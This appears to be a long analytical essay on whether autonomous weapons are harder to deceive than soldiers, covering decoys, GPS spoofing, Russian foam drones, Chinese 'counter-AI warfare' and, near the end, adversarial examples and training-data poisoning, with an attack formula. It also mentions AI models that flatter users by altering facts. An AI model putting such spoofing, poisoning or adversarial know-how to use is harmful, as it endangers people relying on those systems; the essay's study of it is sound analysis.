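Another argument for machines, which Heller does not make, is that an enemy has fewer ways to pressure them. A guard with gambling debts may open a gate for money. An officer may hand over a map to keep a secret or to protect family in occupied territory. These people knowingly act against their own side. The definition of undue influence covers them, but most discussions of gullible soldiers leave them out. A drone has no debts, secrets or family, and four nights of shelling cannot wear down its judgment.

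At the moment of attack, an autonomous weapon is harder to corrupt than a human guard, at least if it does not read or answer messages. But people write a drone's software, maintain it, and mark the target area on its map. An enemy can bribe or blackmail any of them, and may get more for the money than from a guard, who can open one gate on one night. A technician with access to the updates may be able to change how every drone of that type behaves, and the drones cannot detect signs that he has taken a bribe, such as unexplained spending.

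Armies can make such manipulation harder. Arkin proposes that any change to the rules of war stored permanently in a robot should require keys from two people, so that an enemy would have to corrupt both. Heller reports that several roboticists think a weapon could be designed to reject even a commander's order to attack anything it has classified as civilian. A bribed commander could then not order a massacre directly, but could still cause one by making the weapon misclassify civilians.

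Machines have a counterpart to human exhaustion too. A drone's battery runs down, and an interceptor that fires at decoys runs out of missiles. An enemy can cause either without impairing the machine's judgment.

### What Heller says about deliberate deception

Heller says almost nothing about deliberately deceiving machines. His argument does not address decoys, false navigation signals, altered images or corrupted training data, and he mentions hacking only in a footnote, as part of someone else's list of possible causes of accidents. The exception is perfidy, such as when a fighter raises a white flag in order to shoot the soldiers who come to capture him.

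He sees no obvious way to compare how well people and machines detect perfidy, and no reason to expect a large difference. If soldiers could generally tell a real surrender from a false one, he argues, fighters would have stopped faking surrender long ago, because it usually requires them to expose themselves. He adds that soldiers also have to infer intentions from actions, and that a machine could recognise a hand reaching for a rifle as quickly as they do. A machine would probably also wait longer before firing, because it has no instinct for self-preservation.

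The first point does not show that soldiers are easier to mislead than machines, because perfidy would survive even if it worked on one soldier in five and four machines in five. The point about waiting is better. Waiting would help against an enemy who wants to provoke a hasty shot at civilians, which is a common aim in guerrilla war. But an enemy who wants to get close to the machine and destroy it benefits from every second that it waits.

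He also argues that the law of war depends mostly on visible signs. A uniform makes someone a target and raised hands protect him, whatever he is thinking, so applying the law often means recognising objects. This makes the law easier to program but also easier to exploit, because an enemy can copy any visible sign. Human soldiers have to respect the same signs, but they can grow suspicious and approach a surrendering man from behind cover.

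### Schwarz and Renic's reply

The most direct reply comes from Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They agree that soldiers are flawed and that putting a person in a supervisory role does not solve every problem, but they deny that the case against autonomous weapons depends on soldiers being good. Their objection is that machines "cannot understand human contexts", have no experiences of their own to draw on, are insensitive to vulnerability, and have no conception of the value of a life. Even a soldier who fires into an area without knowing who is there understands what it means to kill someone. The laws of war, they argue, were written for flawed humans who have this understanding, and a machine does not fit into them no matter how accurately it shoots.

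They also object to the terms of the comparison. In their view, Heller describes soldiers as if they were robots with uncorrected processing errors. If recognising a surrender is "little more than object recognition", as he puts it, the machine has an advantage before anyone compares results. A comparison of error rates also leaves out what people know from having been in a situation, because that knowledge is hard to measure.

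Schwarz and Renic's other main demand is that machines be judged by what they actually do. They apply the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does to Heller's evidence. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a weapons detector with nearly 95 per cent. The second figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much of a guide to performance on a battlefield, where image quality is poor and recognising what people are doing is harder than recognising what they are holding. Their military example is the American targeting programme Maven, in which a person could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

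One passage in their reply deals directly with deception. They quote the defence researcher Paddy Walker, who warns that small differences between training data and what a weapon senses can substantially change its behaviour, and that an adversary can cause the same effect by poisoning the data. Walker also mentions camouflage. This is the strongest point against Heller on manipulation, but they make it in passing, as another reason the technology is unreliable, and give no figures.

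### What is left to evidence

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) makes a more modest claim than his earlier article sometimes seemed to make. He argues that machines and soldiers have to be compared separately for each kind of combat. Machines may soon do better in the air and at sea, but in close fighting in dense cities this may take decades or never happen. He holds that a state that wants to use a weapon has to prove that the weapon does at least as well as soldiers. He also points out that his critics do not dispute the research on human bias and have no method for removing that bias. A machine, by contrast, can train on far more situations than a soldier can, and its training does not have to simulate the fear of death.

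Bo, another participant in the symposium, questions whether the proof is possible. She argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that comparing humans with autonomous weapons is the wrong approach, and Heller quotes two of her reasons. There are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with, and an accuracy rate from a test sample may not hold in new circumstances. Heller answers that training cannot prepare soldiers for every circumstance either. His answer is fair for accidents, but accuracy rates are less reliable under deception, because the enemy looks for the circumstances in which the weapon does worst and creates them. A weapon that labels 95 vehicles in 100 correctly is of little use if the enemy can make all of his vehicles look like the other five. Soldiers have the same weakness once an enemy has found a trick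 that works on them.

The exchange settles that human experience does not guarantee good judgment, since Schwarz and Renic defend soldiers without claiming that they judge well under fire. It also shows that accuracy figures from shops and hotels cannot support Heller's prediction. Evidence could not resolve the whole disagreement, because even if a machine turned out to be harder to fool than any soldier, Schwarz and Renic could still object that it does not understand what killing is.

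Whether an autonomous machine would be harder to fool than a human soldier is an empirical question, and nobody in the symposium reports a test in which people and machines faced the same deception. In the Patriot experiment, operators were misled at a moment the researchers chose and their errors were counted, but no machine judged the same aircraft.

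## The view that people and machines are deceived together

A test that compared soldiers with machines would be a little artificial, because armies rarely use one without the other. An operator watches a drone's video with the software's labels already drawn on it. An officer decides where to send an autonomous weapon by looking at a map that other software filled in. If an enemy gets a false vehicle onto that map, it may be unclear whether the enemy fooled the officer or the software.

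Some soldiers and researchers therefore think that deception targets the whole chain from sensor reading to label to decision, and the speed at which this chain works, rather than just the machine or the human. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues this from experience in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, though his main example doesn't involve artificial intelligence.

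### A fake radio call

On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin's side planned to move men into a trench at Kotlyne the next day but did not know who held it. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command centre for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with an unarmed third and starting to check the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the soldiers holding the position to investigate, apparently with a prisoner.

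Before anyone walked into the trench, the Ukrainians had learned that the Russians held it. In later fighting, they pretended to hold other ground while evacuating survivors elsewhere.

It isn't clear that the Russians believed the call. They may have thought it was nonsense and gone to look anyway, as careful soldiers would. The trick worked either way, because checking gave them away. The usual advice to verify suspicious information therefore carries a risk. A drone that leaves its route to take a second look at a strange object also shows the enemy where it is and what kind of object will divert it.

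This is one participant's account, and the link between the call and the search is based on their timing. Maurin saw people react, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He also discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he stands to gain if armies adopt the proposal.

### Slowing the chain down

Maurin expects a decoy to help whether or not it fools anyone. If the enemy takes it for real, it adds a false target to their map, and if they recognise it, it has still used up an analyst's attention or a classifier's computing capacity. Maurin calls both effects hypotheses, and he notes that a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will learn to label it as fake.

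A decoy could help the enemy even if an analyst recognises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst can check 60 detections an hour, and that 50 real vehicles and 30 decoys come in each hour. The analyst recognises every decoy, but the queue still grows by 20 an hour. After three hours, a new report waits an hour to be checked, and by then the vehicle has probably left. The army can accept the delay or let the software skip the analyst, and the enemy gains something in both cases even though nobody has believed anything false.

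Delay does more harm now than it used to. The Chinese military's newspaper, 解放军报 (PLA Daily, 2021), reports that the time armies needed to get from observing to acting fell from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost none for the armed drones over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. These figures probably come from different kinds of operation, but the trend is plausible. PLA Daily (2020) had earlier warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear as artificial intelligence takes over more of the decisions.

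Kott and Stump (2019), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, also write in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that "both humans and things are susceptible to deception," where "things" are networked sensors, robots and munitions. They expect people and machines to remain largely opaque to each other, so a soldier may have trouble telling when a machine is passing on false information. They also suggest that the capacity to process information may run out before the capacity to transmit it. If so, flooding an enemy with information may work better than jamming his radios.

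### Counter-AI warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have turned some of this into a plan. Under the name "counter-AI warfare", they teach troops to fight the enemy's model as much as his soldiers, according to Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*. The plan has three targets, and Chinese writers recommend attacking all of them at once:

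- Data. For example, coatings and emitters can give a vehicle the radar, heat and even engine-vibration signature of a different type.
- Algorithms. Crafted inputs can upset the "reward" signal, the score by which some systems judge how well they are doing, and send them on fruitless searches.
- Computing power. An army can strike data centres and their links, or fill the air with electromagnetic noise that keeps the enemy's computers busy.

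Singer and Graham attribute this scheme to a PLA Daily article from May 2025. That is almost certainly Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie's piece on counter-AI operations, published on 20 May. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) summarise it briefly in *PLA Watch #5*. Their summary confirms the general aim of anticipating and disrupting the algorithms and decision loops of opponents such as the United States. It does not mention the three targets, so that detail depends on Singer and Graham.

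Some of this is not manipulation, since destroying a data centre with a missile involves no deception. The scheme also concentrates on machines, so it supports only part of the view that people and machines are deceived together.

An older article fits the view better. PLA Daily (2021) describes the Allied preparations for Normandy as "data deception". The Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance planes to the Calais area as to Normandy, bombed twice as many targets there, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs. A German officer or a computer counting the flights would have found two thirds of them around Calais. The officer's fatigue and the computer's lack of lived experience would have made no difference, because the counts were correct and only the obvious conclusion, that the Allies would land at Calais, was false. The article predicts that this kind of deception will spread from people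 to machines.

China's opponents have similar ideas. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by 張志威 in a Taiwanese navy journal, recommends using polluted data and tactical deception against Chinese decision software. An American opinion piece, C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), proposes exploiting Chinese leaders' biases to degrade China's AI systems.

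### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

A night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, best illustrates the Chinese approach. Singer and Graham describe how the Blue force fired on the Red force's artillery, and plumes rose from the batteries it had apparently destroyed. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

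The Red commander had spread decoy guns over the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified them as real, and Blue gave away its firing positions by shooting at them. The side that reacted to the fake at Kotlyne had also revealed its position. The plumes probably made things worse, since anyone checking whether the strike had worked would have seen what looked like hits.

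Singer and Graham give no date for the exercise, and nobody reports how a Blue force without artificial intelligence would have done against the same decoys. It might have fired at them too. An army also has reasons to publicise an exercise in which its commander did well. The story shows how one set of fakes could get past sensors, software and officers in turn, but not how often this would happen in a war.

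### Teaching commanders to overrule the machine

PLA writers also worry about their own side. According to Singer and Graham, PLA Daily warned in April 2025 that commanders can become dependent on the technology and amplify biases in its training data. It proposed simulations that include deception and war games in which officers must spot bad advice from the machine and override it. Instructors could then see when an officer overruled a wrong algorithm and have him explain why. An air force drone regiment had already mixed real and fake targets in a drill in August 2023.

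This training can help only if the officer knows something the algorithm doesn't, and other Chinese plans would make that less likely. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) argue in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, another PLA Daily article, that the thinker in war is becoming a blend of human and machine. In their account, algorithms will rate how reliable incoming information is and filter out the clutter. The commander will get a finished product instead of raw data, and every unit will get the same updated picture.

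Zhang and Meng do not discuss an enemy who plants information that the algorithm rates as reliable. The commander would then see the false information, while the algorithm might have discarded the few details that contradicted it as irrelevant. He could check with another unit, but that unit would be seeing the same filtered information.

The software may also favour what its user already thinks. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that PLA Daily has called for action against AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. Such models would make Magruder's principle easier to apply, since a weaker fake might be enough to deceive staff whose software confirms what they already believe.

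It is uncertain whether officers would overrule their systems. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that give human commanders the final authority over AI-enabled operations. Lim points out that the newspaper shows what the institution endorses, not what officers privately believe. Officers also need experience to judge when to overrule a machine, and Lim notes that the army is losing its experienced commanders. Five of the six men whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone.

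### Does a human check help?

On the whole-chain view, as in the school bus example, a human check requires that the person have information of his own. The check might be weak in a system sold by the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco. The system dispatches drones, models the battlefield from their data, tracks targets and plans the strikes. According to a company video described in Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025), it does almost everything autonomously except give the command to fire. If the person giving that command sees only the system's own model of the battlefield, he will have little reason to reject a decoy that appears in it.

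In a hypothetical example, an enemy puts out 100 dummy launchers. A camera model classifies 50 of them as real, and the weapon attacks only if a second check also classifies the target as real.

| Second check | Share of the 50 it accepts | Dummies attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Person who sees only the label | 96% | 48 |
| Person who sees the same camera image | 60% | 30 |
| Person with a separate source of information | 20% | 10 |
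| Heat sensor, cold dummies | 20% | 10 |
| Heat sensor, dummies with a heater inside | 80% | 40 |

If machines fail for lack of context, as the first view holds, a person looking at the same image should catch much of what the model misses. But if soldiers are the easier target, as the second holds, the person may add little, or may even convince himself that correct labels are wrong. The whole-chain view implies that both can be right, depending on what the person can see and how much time he has. This makes it more useful to system designers, but also harder to refute.

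The view is wrong if it means that people and machines always fall for the same fakes, since the altered school bus fooled only the classifier. A designer still has to know which fakes each part of the chain accepts, and so still has to compare people and machines, though on this narrower question. The view does explain how a mistake passes along the chain. An enemy has to fool only one part if each part passes on what it received, but has to fool them all if each part checks for itself.

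People still make targeting decisions when a weapon has no operator. An enemy can let a reconnaissance aircraft see his dummies so that an officer draws a target box around them. The autonomous weapon then flies to the box and detects the same dummies. The same deception has fooled the officer and the weapon a few hours apart, and the weapon's detection will seem to confirm the officer's judgment.

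### Does a second sensor help?

Kott and Stump recommend combining different kinds of data, partly because manipulated images are very hard to detect in isolation. This is consistent with the whole-chain view, subject to the reservation in the last row of the table. A heat sensor is a good check on a camera until the enemy puts a heater in the dummy. The sensor still has some value after that because it forces the enemy to build a more expensive dummy, but the two sensors no longer fail independently.

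The rule for combining the sensors matters too. Suppose each sensor recognises 90 per cent of real launchers, and their misses are independent. If the weapon attacks only when both sensors recognise a launcher, it will recognise 81 per cent of real ones, and the enemy can protect a real launcher by hiding only its heat. If one sensor is enough, the weapon will miss only 1 per cent of real launchers. But if the heat sensor accepts 20 per cent of the cold dummies as real, whether or not the camera does, the weapon will attack 60 out of 100 dummies, more than it would with the camera alone.

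## How well decoys and false navigation signals work

The United States built an early network of sensors, computers and bombers in southern Laos, and the North Vietnamese had about five years to try simple tricks on it. From 1967, aircraft dropped some 20,000 battery-powered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads that carried North Vietnamese supplies south. Some sensors picked up engine noise and voices, and others detected ground vibrations. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers tracked each convoy, and strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes. People still chose the targets, but often nobody had seen a truck, so the aircraft scattered bombs over a whole stretch of road.

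Wind, thunder, rain and especially frogs caused many false alarms in the sensors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the North Vietnamese tried to cause more by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees. The evidence that they also played recordings of vehicle noise is weaker. Nalty's official US Air Force history, *The War against Trucks* (2005), says that the enemy could deceive a sensor, "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises." The usual story that the tapes drew bombers onto empty jungle is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted such raids.

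The North Vietnamese may have deceived the network less than they could have. Captured soldiers told interrogators that they had orders to whisper near sensors and to cut firewood instead of breaking it. Whispering was useless against the most common type, which measured ground vibrations. The Americans knew that an enemy could jam the radio link between sensors and aircraft, but as of September 1971 they had recorded no attempt. (The prisoners had all travelled on foot, so truck crews may have known more.)

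### Trucks made of logs

North Vietnamese tricks against American aircrews are better documented. The North Vietnamese built fake truck parks out of wood and canvas, and single fake trucks out of rocks and logs. They also put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks. When an aircraft hit one of these wrecks, the fire blinded the aircraft's infrared sensor and looked like a newly destroyed truck.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official, estimated that the claims implied at least ten wrecks for every mile of road, but the photographs did not show them. One gunship pilot insisted that rock piles could not produce such big fires, but admitted that reconnaissance flights the next day usually found "nothing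 there, not a thing", which he attributed to quick repairs and clearing of wrecks. He may have been partly right, since an Air Force historian later found that North Vietnam's truck imports roughly matched the claimed losses.

The share of the total due to deception is therefore unknown. However, the dummies and fuel cans were meant to fool both people and sensors, and the people had good reason to want a burning truck to be real.

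Late in the campaign, the drivers also moved much of their traffic to dusk, a tactic that required no deception. The infrared sensors and low-light cameras worked badly at that hour, and the black gunships stood out against the sky.

### How a receiver gets its position

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its distance from each of several satellites by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A false delay of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) in one signal therefore adds about 300 metres to the calculated distance.

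The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which affects every measurement equally:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

A receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. If a forger delays all the signals by the same microsecond, the receiver sets its clock wrong but computes the same position. If the forger delays only one signal while many satellites are in view, the distances no longer meet at a single point, and a good receiver can discard the odd one. To mislead a drone about its position, the forger has to change the signals by different amounts that are all consistent with the same false position.

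This makes careful spoofing much harder than jamming. But spoofing gives the drone no warning, whereas a jammed receiver reports that it has no position, so the drone can switch to another navigation method.

### The White Sands test

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team spoofed a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was an unmodified Hornet Mini, similar to those police forces used. It was hovering about 18 metres above the ground while the team transmitted false navigation signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) report in *Drone Hack* that the signals captured its receiver at once. The navigation software computed that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it down towards the ground. A safety pilot was there to keep it from going out of control.

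The drone's altimeter should have prevented this, because the drone took its height from the altimeter and ignored the height from satellite navigation. But its software also used the vertical *speed* from satellite navigation to predict the next height, which introduced the false climb before the altimeter corrected the prediction.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the error can become. Suppose that the false signal reports a climb of 2 metres per second, and that once a second the software corrects 10 per cent of the gap between its prediction and the altimeter. The error grows until each correction cancels the next false climb:

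error = (1 − 0.1) × 2 / 0.1 = 18 metres

An autopilot trying to hold a height of 18 metres would then fly the drone into the ground, although its altimeter worked perfectly throughout.

The equipment cost around $1,000, according to WIRED's *Drone Hijacking?* (2012), but the software took four years to develop. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build something similar within a year. They also found that crashing a drone this way is much easier than steering it. To steer it once the false signal has replaced the real one, the attacker has to do the autopilot's job, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within about a metre at every moment. Making an autonomous weapon miss is therefore much easier than redirecting it to a particular building.

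### Iran's claim and drones in the wrong country

The test attracted attention partly because Iran had captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone six months earlier, in December 2011. The drone had only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer said Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, so it headed home on autopilot, and had then sent false coordinates that made it land in Iran.

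Shepard and colleagues call this account "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to forge. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed those signals too, if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian ones. The US Air Force denied Iran's account and said it knew the cause, according to SecurityWeek, but the government did not publish an explanation. Precise steering was difficult at White Sands, which counts against Iran's account because landing a drone requires very precise steering. Shepard and colleagues infer a rough landing from the damage, which fits Iran's account but would also fit an ordinary malfunction.

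Drones that turn up in the wrong country today raise the same problem. In September 2025, Russian drones entered NATO airspace over Poland. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus said that electronic warfare had thrown drones off course. A radar track alone can't show whether somebody programmed the route, jamming left the drones to drift, or spoofing led them across the border. Investigators could find out from a drone's receiver log or a recording of the signals in the area, but armies have little reason to publish either. The same is true of stray drones around the Baltic, where pilots and ships' crews have complained of navigation interference for years.

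False navigation signals can divert a drone, but it is unclear how often they have done so in the war in Ukraine. The country's public tallies don't help much, because they may count diverted drones together with destroyed ones. After an attack in October 2025, for example, Ukraine reported that it had "shot down or jammed" 349 of 433 missiles and drones, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

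### Navigation that is harder to fake

An inertial navigation system measures a drone's acceleration and rotation to calculate how far it has moved from its last known position. It uses no outside signal, so an enemy has nothing to jam or forge. Russia's main armed drone for attacks on Ukrainian cities, the Geran-2, carries such a system as a backup. StrategyPage's *The Russian October Air Campaign In Ukraine* (2026) describes the system as unjammable but less accurate than satellite navigation.

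The inaccuracy comes from small errors that add up. If the system's measurement of acceleration is off by a constant *a*, the position error after time *t* is roughly ½ × *a* × *t*². With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the drone is 1.8 metres off after one minute and 180 metres off after ten minutes, in which time a Geran flies about 30 kilometres.

Software can compare the two systems and raise an alarm when they disagree by more than drift would cause. This catches a false signal that suddenly shifts the drone's reported position by a kilometre, but misses one that pulls the drone 100 metres aside over ten minutes, because drift alone could cause a disagreement of that size. A more accurate inertial system costs more but drifts less, so the software can detect smaller diversions.

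Visual navigation, which matches the ground below to stored pictures, can correct the drift without any radio signal. It works poorly over water, fresh snow or fog, and a town may no longer match its picture after a month of shelling. It also makes the drone dependent on image recognition, which an enemy can attack with altered images.

Another defence is authentication, in which the satellite adds a digital signature that a forger cannot produce. In 2012 this was only a proposal for civilian GPS, and it left up to five minutes between checks of each signal, long enough for a Geran to fly 15 kilometres. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed navigation messages since 2025. Receivers still need further checks, because a signature shows who wrote a message but not how long it took to arrive, so a genuine signal that somebody records and retransmits can still give a false distance.

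A drone that detects spoofing still needs another way to navigate. If it falls back on a less secure signal, as experts suspected the RQ-170 did, enemies can jam the more secure signal to force the drone onto one they can forge.

### Foam drones that look armed

Russia sends two kinds of cheap decoy, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, along with armed drones such as the Geran. Foam and wood reflect little of a radar's signal, so the decoys alone would look much smaller on radar than a Geran. Both therefore carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that bends radio waves more strongly near its centre. The ball focuses radar waves onto metal on its far side, which reflects them back the way they came. The echo grows with the fourth power of the ball's radius, so doubling the radius makes the echo sixteen times stronger.

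Maurin says the resulting echo is close enough to an armed drone's for defenders to treat it as a threat. The Gerbera also looks like a Geran and flies alongside it, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). The radar correctly detects a strong echo from that point in the sky, but defenders can't tell from the echo whether the drone carries a warhead.

Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks were decoys. Other counts are lower. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* puts the share at about 40 per cent of the 5,298 drones that Russia launched in October 2025, and a Ukrainian air force spokesman gave the same percentage. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 per cent were decoys. For April 2026, the Institute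 for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 6,583 launches, 4,335 of them strike drones. If all the others were decoys, their share had fallen to 34 per cent.

### What a decoy costs the defender

According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. *Drone Saturation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price of an armed drone at $20,000 to $50,000. Ukraine and its allies have responded with small drones that chase and destroy other drones. The Ukrainian Sting costs $2,500, and the American Merops system, which Poland, Romania and Denmark have deployed, uses interceptors that cost around $15,000 each, according to Army Technology.

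The table shows how many dollars the defender spends for each dollar the attacker loses. The figures are based on a $500,000 missile, a $10,000 decoy and a $35,000 armed drone, with every missile hitting its target.

| Interceptor | Against a decoy | Against an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Missile ($500,000) | 50 | 14 |
| Merops interceptor ($15,000) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Sting ($2,500) | 0.25 | 0.07 |

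A defender who shoots down drones with missiles spends more than the drones cost, even when they are armed. Sting interceptors are cheap enough that the defender spends less than the attacker even on decoys, as long as more than one in four Stings hits its target. Stings are no better than missiles at telling decoys from armed drones, but each mistake costs the defender less.

The cost ratio also does not show that firing the missile was a mistake. Suppose that 60 per cent of the drones are armed, that an armed drone has an even chance of reaching a power station if nobody stops it, and that a hit does $2 million of damage. An unidentified drone that nobody stops then does 0.6 × 0.5 × $2 million = $600,000 of damage on average, so a $500,000 missile is worth firing. A commander who knows exactly how many decoys are in the air, and so has not been given a false belief, should still shoot because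 he cannot tell which drones are armed.

It is hard to establish whether the decoys have helped Russia hit more targets. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* reports a hit rate close to 20 per cent in October 2025, a significant increase on the year before, and links the increase to the strategy of saturating the defences. Unmanned Airspace (2026) cites a study that credits better drones for a rise in hits from 2–3 per cent of all launches, including decoys, in early 2025 to 9 per cent that March. If decoys made up 40 per cent of launches then too, 15 per cent of the armed drones hit their targets, which is closer to the CSIS figure. Russia also began to fly its drones higher, out of reach of guns on the ground, and nobody has separated the effect of the decoys from these other changes.

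### Telling decoys from armed drones

Software that recognises decoys helps most when interceptors are scarce. In a hypothetical attack, 60 armed drones and 40 decoys approach, and every interceptor destroys its target. One version of the software recognises 80 per cent of the decoys and never mistakes an armed drone for one. A worse version recognises the same share of decoys but also wrongly classifies 10 per cent of the armed drones as decoys.

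| Situation | Armed drones that get through 50 interceptors | Armed drones that get through 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 10 | 0 |
| 40 decoys, no recognition | 30 | 0 |
| 40 decoys, better software | 16 | 0 |
| 40 decoys, worse software | 16 | 6 |

With 50 interceptors, both versions almost halve the damage. The worse version's mistakes hardly matter because many armed drones would have got through anyway. With 100 interceptors, the defender would do better to switch the worse version off and shoot at everything.

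The Ukrainian spokesman warned that decoys, including the Gerbera, can carry explosives. Software trained on known decoys might therefore label a Gerbera correctly and still be wrong to let it pass. By arming a few of them, Russia can make it risky to ignore the rest.

Adding a different kind of sensor can help, and Merops combines radar with cameras and infrared. The US Air Force measured the benefit on its sensor network in Laos in 1971, when it tested detectors that picked up radio noise from the ignition of petrol engines. Technicians heard trucks 6 per cent of the time when they switched on the jungle microphones at random, and 50 per cent of the time when they listened only after a nearby ignition detector had responded. A buffalo or a tape recorder would not set off an ignition detector, because neither has spark plugs. But diesel trucks have none either, so a rule that required both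 signals would have let diesel convoys through. The figures also come from ordinary traffic, not from an enemy who was trying to set off both sensors.

The lens on a Gerbera makes it look larger only on radar. Defenders could also use an infrared camera to check for the heat of a larger engine, and a microphone to check for its sound. Russia could imitate the heat and sound too, but that would make the decoy more expensive, and there is little point in a decoy that costs as much as an armed drone.

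### A person at the same console

Most of these tricks would also fool a person who had only the machine's data. A radar operator works from the same Gerbera echo as the software does. A pilot whose display showed the White Sands drone climbing would have steered it down, as the autopilot did. Anyone standing nearby with good eyesight could have seen the drone sinking, even with very little experience of life.

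Decoys on the ground work on people too. According to The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*, an American brigade used inflatable guns and false radio signals in an exercise to lure its opponents into attacking and giving away their positions. The same thing happened at Zhurihe, where the losing side had AI-assisted targeting. Some decoys closely resemble real equipment at the distances from which drones observe them, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian-American group, so an analyst's knowledge of tanks doesn't help much in telling them apart.

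Human experience would have helped against some of the Vietnamese tricks but not others. A person listening to a microphone could probably tell a buffalo from a truck by drawing on experience that a vibration sensor lacked. Crews on the relay aircraft did listen, and they recorded truck horns, shouting, and the screams of men hit by a tree they had cut down to get at a sensor. But a good recording of a truck would have fooled the crews too, and a chemical reading from a bucket of urine looks like one from a column of soldiers to anyone who examines it.

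Some decoys work only if the victim knows about the real weapon they imitate. In late 2025, observers spotted the first Russian attack drone with a real air-to-air missile, which threatened the Ukrainian aircraft that hunt such drones. Russia has since begun to fit mock-up missiles, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister says the aim is to intimidate aircrews and distract interceptor units. A pilot who has heard about the real missiles has good reason to keep away. An interceptor drone with no information about them would fly straight at the target, which is the correct response to a mock-up.

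## How image recognition is misled and how models are corrupted before use

In 2018, researchers printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different angles. A person would have seen a turtle with an odd shell, but a weapon using that classifier to find rifles might have shot whoever was carrying it.

A year later, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center named the military among the areas most immediately affected by attacks of this kind. It warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. Researchers have since tested such attacks outdoors, where they mostly work much worse than in the laboratory. Corrupting a model during development, however, may be easier than people used to think.

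### How tiny changes add up

The turtle is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered so that a trained model misclassifies it, often in a way that a person would not notice or would not be fooled by. The method turns training around. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss:

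maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), with no entry of *d* larger than *ε* in either direction

Here *x* is the picture as a list of pixel values, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, *L* the loss and *d* the change to the picture. The limit *ε* keeps the change too small to see.

A very simple model shows why this works. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is above zero. A certain picture scores 0.5. Changing one value by 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 steps of brightness on a screen, moves the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can change every value by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score:

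total change = 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.92

The score drops from 0.5 to −0.42, so the model no longer recognizes the truck. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by less than 0.02, because its positive and negative effects nearly cancel out. A model can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still fail on this image.

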